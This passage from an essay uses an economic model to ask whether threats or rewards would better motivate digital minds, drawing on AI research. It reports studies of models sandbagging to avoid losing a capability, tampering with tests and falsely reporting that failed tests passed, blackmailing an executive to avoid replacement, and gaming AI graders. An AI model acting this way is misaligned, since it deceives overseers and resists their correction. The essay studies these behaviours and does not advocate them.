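The test is better evidence about threats as a practical trick than about the effort margin. A model that doesn't know the answer to a chemistry question can't find it by trying harder, just as flogging can't teach an untrained pruner where to cut. The threats were also absurd. *Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that threats were associated with better performance in three models, but acknowledges that its design can't establish what caused the improvement.

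Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, used more varied work, with 1,305 small tasks from programming to creative writing. They put short messages before the tasks, including promises of money, threats of punishment, and statements that the work was pointless. Promises and threats raised the motivation that five older models reported, but had mixed effects on their performance. The messages meant to be discouraging reliably made the work worse. One of them ended with "there is no point in trying hard", which a model could reasonably read as an instruction to make less effort.

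In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran the best test so far of whether a model will work for something it prefers. They first asked seven models to choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and worked out each model's ranking. Then they told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay, grant summary, incident report or translation won a competition. Other models judged the entries without knowing what was at stake.

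| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against an ordinary request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

Across 8,400 pairs, the models did no better work for outcomes they preferred, but they did better work when told in the prompt how important it was to do well. The models therefore had effort in reserve, and the researchers got at least some of it by asking. Some of the gain may be padding, since incident reports were 66 words longer with that prompt and judges tended to prefer longer ones. But the translations also became more fluent.

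An owner has little reason to develop threats if a sentence of encouragement takes almost no effort and works this well. Still, Zhou and Ackerman tested rewards rather than threats, and the rewards went to other people. In *Value Leakage* (2026), who would receive a donation did affect how long models kept working at the task that earned it. Outcomes may affect a model's persistence more than the quality of what it writes.

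Models sometimes respond to descriptions of pain. Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues (2024) told models that the option worth the most points in a simple game came with a pain penalty, and some gave up the points once the described pain was bad enough. But that choice takes only one word, so it doesn't show that the same threat would make them write a better program.

### Models that hold back

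Models wrote worse entries for Zhou and Ackerman's harmful causes even after the researchers removed outright refusals, which suggests that models can do less than their best without indicating it. Alexander Meinke and colleagues reported a clearer case in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024). They gave models an arithmetic test and let them read a document stating that their mathematical ability would be removed if they scored above 50 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99 percent to 34 percent.

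This result complicates the case for using threats. When the document described a bad consequence of doing well, the model hid what it could do, as some slaves did. A threat to punish failure would give the model the opposite incentive, unless the owner used good results to set higher quotas.

It is harder to show that effort is a burden to a model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) let 20 models choose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, then do the one they chose. Some tasks were tedious, such as alphabetizing words, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, even when both kinds required equally long answers. More capable models showed this preference more strongly.

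Wang and colleagues point out that developers often reward models for doing tedious work, so training doesn't easily explain why the models prefer to avoid it. They may have picked up the preference from human writing, in which people often complain about boring jobs. A model that prefers ten conversions to twenty may still do all twenty well when nobody offers it a choice. Comparing its error rates on the first ten and the last ten would show whether the tedium affects the work.

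### What "desperation" does to the work

Fenoaltea's claim that anxiety spoils care has a partial parallel in one language model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories and found a distinct pattern for each emotion. They could then measure how strongly the "desperate" pattern appeared during other work, or add the pattern to the model's activity themselves, a technique called steering.

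In one test, the model had to write a function to add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its honest solution was too slow. It then found that the lists used to test it shared a mathematical property, and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the "desperate" pattern grew stronger with each failure, peaked as the model considered cheating, and faded once the shortcut passed.

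Steering toward desperation made the model cheat more often on tasks like this, and steering toward calm made it cheat less. When steered toward desperation, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. An overseer who read the reasoning for signs of panic could have missed the desperation.

Anger had a more complicated effect. In a fictional scenario, an early version of the model was about to be replaced by another AI system and had learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. Adding a moderate amount of anger made the model more likely to blackmail him. With a large amount, it told the whole company about the affair, losing its leverage. This resembles the human pattern in which arousal helps up to a point and then disrupts tasks that require planning, although one scenario is very weak evidence.

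Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (*Breaking Bad*, 2026) looked for a broader state, the sense that a task is going badly. They extracted a pattern for this state from 1,774 stories about everyday tasks, none of which involved cheating. In the model Qwen3.6-27B, the pattern grew stronger over the ten turns before the model tampered with an impossible programming test, and weakened afterward. On a task where the model normally cheated 97 percent of the time, partly suppressing the pattern reduced cheating to 39 percent.

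The suppressed model still recognized that the tests were impossible, but kept trying honest fixes for longer. Suppressing the pattern twice as strongly ended the cheating because the model mostly stopped noticing its failures. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that a failed test had passed. If the parallel with people holds, an owner who wanted careful work would not want a worker who could not worry either.

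Other models behaved differently. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern was strong in runs that failed, whether or not the model cheated, so it couldn't explain why some runs ended in cheating.

These experiments support Fenoaltea only indirectly. The researchers added the patterns directly instead of threatening the model, and most of the tasks had no honest solution. Cheating is also closer to the faked results of Soviet camp prisoners, or to a pruner who meets his quota by ruining the vines, than to carelessness. A better test would give models difficult but solvable programming tasks, threaten some of them, and count the hidden errors. *Under Pressure* (2026) comes close to this by sending small models calm, urgent or shaming messages after a failed attempt. But its "pressure" message says a narrow shortcut is acceptable, so a model that takes the shortcut may just be obeying.

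The research also bears on whether a model could hold a grudge. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion patterns mostly reflect whatever the model is reading or about to write, and they found no sign of a lasting mood in its internal activity. The model can still look back at earlier parts of a conversation, so a threat made early on could affect its later work. A new conversation starts without that text, so a present-day model could carry a grudge from one job to the next only if the operator saved a record of the threat and showed it to the model again, or trained the model on it.

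## Whether cheap checking of digital work would make punishment effective

Suppose a digital mind can suffer, finds effort a burden and holds some of it back. In Dari-Mattiacci's model, its owner will prefer threats to rewards if *k*, the relative cost of punishment, is below *q*/(1 − *q*), where *q* is the signal quality. Computers could raise *q* and lower *k*, and both changes favor threats. The owner can test a program the worker wrote thousands of times, log everything the worker did, and compare its results with those of other copies. He can also repair the damage from a punishment by restoring the worker from a saved copy.

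If *q* is 0.95 and *k* is 0.1, a unit of effort costs the owner about 1.06 units with rewards and less than 0.01 with threats. Under these assumptions, digital minds would be in a worse position than Roman vinedressers, whose owners had trouble judging their work and lost money by injuring them.

### Checking results and checking effort

A proof checker can show an operator that a digital mind has failed to prove a theorem, but not whether the mind was lazy or the theorem was too hard. Suppose a mind that tries its best can prove 30 percent of the theorems it attempts, and one that coasts can prove 15 percent. If the operator punishes every failure, he will punish the hardworking mind 70 percent of the time. Coasting raises the risk only to 85 percent, so the punishment has to be almost seven times as bad as the extra effort to make trying worthwhile.

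The operator can avoid this problem by setting a hundred theorems of similar difficulty and punishing the mind only if it proves fewer than 23. He would then wrongly punish about 5 percent of the minds that tried and miss about 2 percent of those that made little effort, so the threatened punishment would need to be only slightly worse than the work. A planter might have needed years to build a record like this, but the owner of a digital mind could do it in an afternoon by giving each of a hundred copies a different theorem.

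Comparing copies only with one another is less reliable, because identical copies have the same reasons to hold back effort and may all do so equally, like a field gang that slows down together. The operator would need an outside standard, such as how well the same mind worked when it was eager to.

### When rewards are nearly free

Dari-Mattiacci measured every cost relative to the cost of a unit of reward. These relative costs don't show how much money is at stake, which matters if a digital mind is very cheap to reward. The following extension of his model is not in his papers.

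Let *r* be what the owner pays for a reward just large enough to make up for a day's extra effort. An equally strong punishment costs him *kr*. His expected daily costs are

reward: *rq*/(2*q* − 1)

punishment: *kr*(1 − *q*)/(2*q* − 1)

Which is cheaper still depends only on *k* and *q*. But the amount he saves by using threats is

saving = *r* × [*q* − *k*(1 − *q*)]/(2*q* − 1)

so it shrinks in proportion to *r*. The table keeps *q* at 0.95 and *k* at 0.1.

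| Cost of a sufficient reward (*r*) | Daily cost of rewarding | Daily cost of threatening | Saving from threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $105.56 | $0.56 | $105.00 |
| $4 | $4.22 | $0.02 | $4.20 |
| $0.01 | about $0.01 | almost nothing | about $0.01 |

A reward of $100 a day is comparable to a wage, and an owner who had to pay it would have a strong motive to use threats instead. If an hour of leisure were enough, the reward might cost about $4 in computing. If a few seconds of intense pleasure were enough, it might cost a cent, and the owner would gain almost nothing from cruelty.

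Rewards could also become cheaper while punishments do not. If a reward costs one cent and an equally strong punishment costs 40 cents, *k* is 40. This is above the limit of 19 for this signal quality, so rewards would be cheaper than threats.

The value of *r* depends on what the mind wants. A Roman who freed his steward lost the steward's labor, whereas the owner of an emulation could free one copy and keep another at work. But the copy still at work might not see this as a reward. A mind that wanted to control its own earnings, or to stop working for its owner, could be as expensive to satisfy as a person.

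### Running the task again

An operator who can recognize bad work may not need to motivate anyone. Suppose each attempt at a task costs $10 and a mind succeeds 80 percent of the time without any incentive. If the operator discards failures and tries again, he pays an average of $12.50 per success. A threat that raised the success rate to 90 percent would lower this to $11.11, saving him $1.39 per success. A vineyard owner could not discard bad pruning and try again, because the vine had already been cut.

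Whether checking would make punishment effective depends on how reliably the check rejects bad work. Suppose a test passes all good work and a fifth of bad work. If half of the attempts are good, 83 percent of the work that passes will be good. If the task is so hard that only 5 percent of the attempts are good, only 21 percent of the work that passes will be good. An operator who kept running the hard task until something passed would usually end up with bad work.

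### How well can operators check digital work?

Some digital work is much easier to check than any work a slaveholder had to judge, but some is about as hard to judge as pruning.

| Work | How an operator can check it | What he can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Run a proof checker | Whether it proves the intended theorem |
| Rebuilt program | Compare its output with the original's | Whether anyone can understand or extend the code |
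| Bug fix | Run tests and ask a reviewer | Damage elsewhere and poor design |
| Research proposal | Ask experts | Whether the research would succeed |

Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language, so a digital mind could not use it to pass off a careless proof as a sound one. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) mentions an announcement that Anthropic's Claude had helped produce a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, but that takes far less work than checking the proof.

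Software is almost as easy to check when there is an original to compare it with. In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a test developed with the evaluation group METR, a model has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The new program must produce the same output as the original, including on hidden tests, so the model can't succeed by memorizing the visible answers. Claude Opus 4.7, now an older model, rebuilt a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. The rebuilt program passed all but one of 2,001 tests, though the model may have seen the original code in training. Epoch AI thinks the job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI.

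At that price, an operator could run the job several times and keep the best version. Discarding failures is less attractive for the longest jobs, one of which took 19 days and cost $2,600. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, every model failed the most complex tasks when the benchmark came out. Most new software also has no original to check it against, and the customer may not know exactly what he wants until he has used it.

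### Research judgment

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, so they are not claiming that models will always do badly at open-ended work.

All three also worked on some of the best evidence for the gap. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and $3,000 each to spend on running the model. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original papers' authors firmly rejected the agents' papers, which scored 2 and 1 out of 6. These reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but a second model made most of the same mistakes when it repeated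 one of the projects.

Both agents finished with over half of the money unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to a poor sense of time and resources, although it looks like a lack of effort. The agents also gave up on their most ambitious ideas within ten hours. A threat might have made them spend the rest of the money, but it would not have helped them choose which experiments to run.

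More recent models have also struggled with work that requires judgment. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on Epoch AI's office tasks and found that the best two met 65 percent of the requirements for a human employee. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the newer versions still did not meet that standard.

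Whether an owner can punish bad work depends partly on how well someone can judge it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then scored the proposals again. The test includes only pairs of proposals that the researchers felt confident about and whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

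The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences on 60 percent of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree on 77 percent. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, and almost all the models were hard to distinguish statistically from guessing.

As a rough illustration, we can treat these percentages as values of *q*, although agreeing with experts is not the same as detecting whether a worker tried.

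| Judge | *q* | Smallest sufficient threat | Mistaken punishments among those who try | Threats cheaper if *k* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 0.60 | 5.0 | 40% | 1.5 |
| Another researcher | 0.77 | 1.9 | 23% | 3.3 |

A slaveholder whose *k* was 3 would offer rewards if he relied on the model and use threats if he relied on the researcher. But if punishing a digital mind costs a tenth as much as rewarding it, threats are cheaper whichever of the two its owner relies on. Poor information protects workers only if punishing them by mistake costs the owner something. A digital mind whose owner can restore it after every punishment might have very little of this protection to lose.

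Ordinary proposals are also harder to judge than the pairs in TASTE. Before discussing them, researchers agreed only an estimated 53 percent of the time. At *q* = 0.53, the threatened punishment would have to be about 17 times as bad as the work. An owner could perhaps inflict that much pain on a digital mind, but the threat would probably make the mind very anxious.

### Work that passes its tests

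If an operator tried to avoid these difficulties by punishing only the failures he can test for, the worker would have a reason to pass the tests and neglect everything else, which is the multitask problem again. Some present-day coding agents have done this without being threatened.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review 296 changes written by AI. Most had passed the automated tests. The maintainers did not know who had written each change. After adjusting for inconsistency in the reviews, METR found that about half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to accept. Some had poor style, while others broke other code or did not fix the problem.

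The adjustment was needed because the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. An operator who punished every rejection would punish about a third of acceptable work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents had no chance to respond to criticism, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what AI can do.

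Tests can also fail to measure what they are meant to protect. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looks at changes that coding agents made in 2025 to speed up software. Only one in nine of these changes included a performance test. In most of the fixes that projects accepted, the new tests also passed on the old, slow code. An operator can't use a test like that to motivate a worker, because a worker who does nothing will pass it.

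Human approval does not solve the problem either. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examines 1,210 accepted bug fixes written by agents and finds that many introduced new problems. Most of these problems were signs of poor design that would make the code harder to maintain. Bugs were less common but often severe. Larger changes introduced more problems, so an operator who rewarded agents for writing more code, or punished them for writing less, could end up with more problems. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) describes a study of over 700 firms in which coding agents led developers to write more code, but did not lead the firms to release more software.

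Other tests are too strict. OpenAI notes that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular solution, so a different solution can fail even if it works. An owner who relied on threats would then punish workers who had done what he wanted.

### Could AI reviewers close the gap?

Software reviewers could read everything a digital mind writes for much less than a human expert would charge. They may also learn to judge kinds of quality that nobody has managed to write a test for. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, tried this with short pitches for management research. Eleven leading models did barely better than chance at judging the pitches' quality. Models that the researchers trained on journals' publication decisions did much better, and also outperformed human experts.

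There are signs of progress elsewhere. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the TASTE pairs whose proposals answered different questions. OpenAI also thinks better models make flawed tests easier to find. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers never recommended accepting the agents' papers and raised many of the objections the human authors later made.

Using many weak reviewers helps much less when they make the same mistakes. If 101 reviewers were each right 60 percent of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 98 percent of the time. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and different models may share them too. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two answers to the same question gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it, and adding more reviewers with this bias would do little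 to correct it.

Workers can also learn what reviewers like. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, has the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares over 90,000 AI-written research proposals with the work of human researchers. In blinded reviews by experts, the AI proposals came closest to recent human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A reviewer who gave too much weight to presentation would overrate them. If an owner punished low ratings, the worker would have even more reason to polish the presentation.

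Better criticism may not lead to better work either. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment mostly responded to bad reviews by adding caveats to their papers instead of changing the research. And if the reviewer is also a digital mind that dislikes its work, the owner has to motivate it too, just as a slaveholder who relied on slave overseers had to motivate them. He would avoid this problem if he could use a reviewer that had no reason to hold back.

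The eventual results of pruning a vine or running a research program are sometimes a better guide to the quality of the work than any reviewer's judgment. By the time a vineyard owner saw those results, the slave who did the pruning might have died or been sold. The owner of a digital mind could keep a copy from the day it finished the work and punish or reward that copy ten years later, so discovering good or bad work late would be more useful for incentives than it was in a vineyard. It would not help much with research whose failure could just as easily be due to bad luck.

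### Anxiety, ill will and unmeasured quality

Even perfect checking would not always make threats the better choice. At *q* = 1, threats save the owner exactly *r*, so they are worth using only if the fear they cause spoils work worth less than *r*. If a day's work is worth $200 and a sufficient reward costs $4, threats stop being worthwhile once fear spoils more than 2 percent of the work. If the reward costs $100, the threshold rises to 50 percent. Anxiety therefore most protects minds that are cheap to reward, provided they have a human-like reaction to fear.

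As checking improves, a mind's ill will does less to protect it from coercion. A resentful mind can't get a false step past the proof checker Lean, and the operator can discard its failed proofs. In ordinary software, though, it could hide a flaw that the tests would miss, and METR's results suggest that plenty of faulty code passes tests even when nobody intends harm.

Unmeasured quality is a problem for strong rewards as well as threats. An owner who needs clear code or good research ideas, but can't reliably recognize them, may do best with a mind that likes the work and has no strong incentive to please a grader. But this protects the mind from punishment only if the owner cares about the quality he can't measure. A company that sells a program once and never has to maintain it may care about little except whether it passes the tests.
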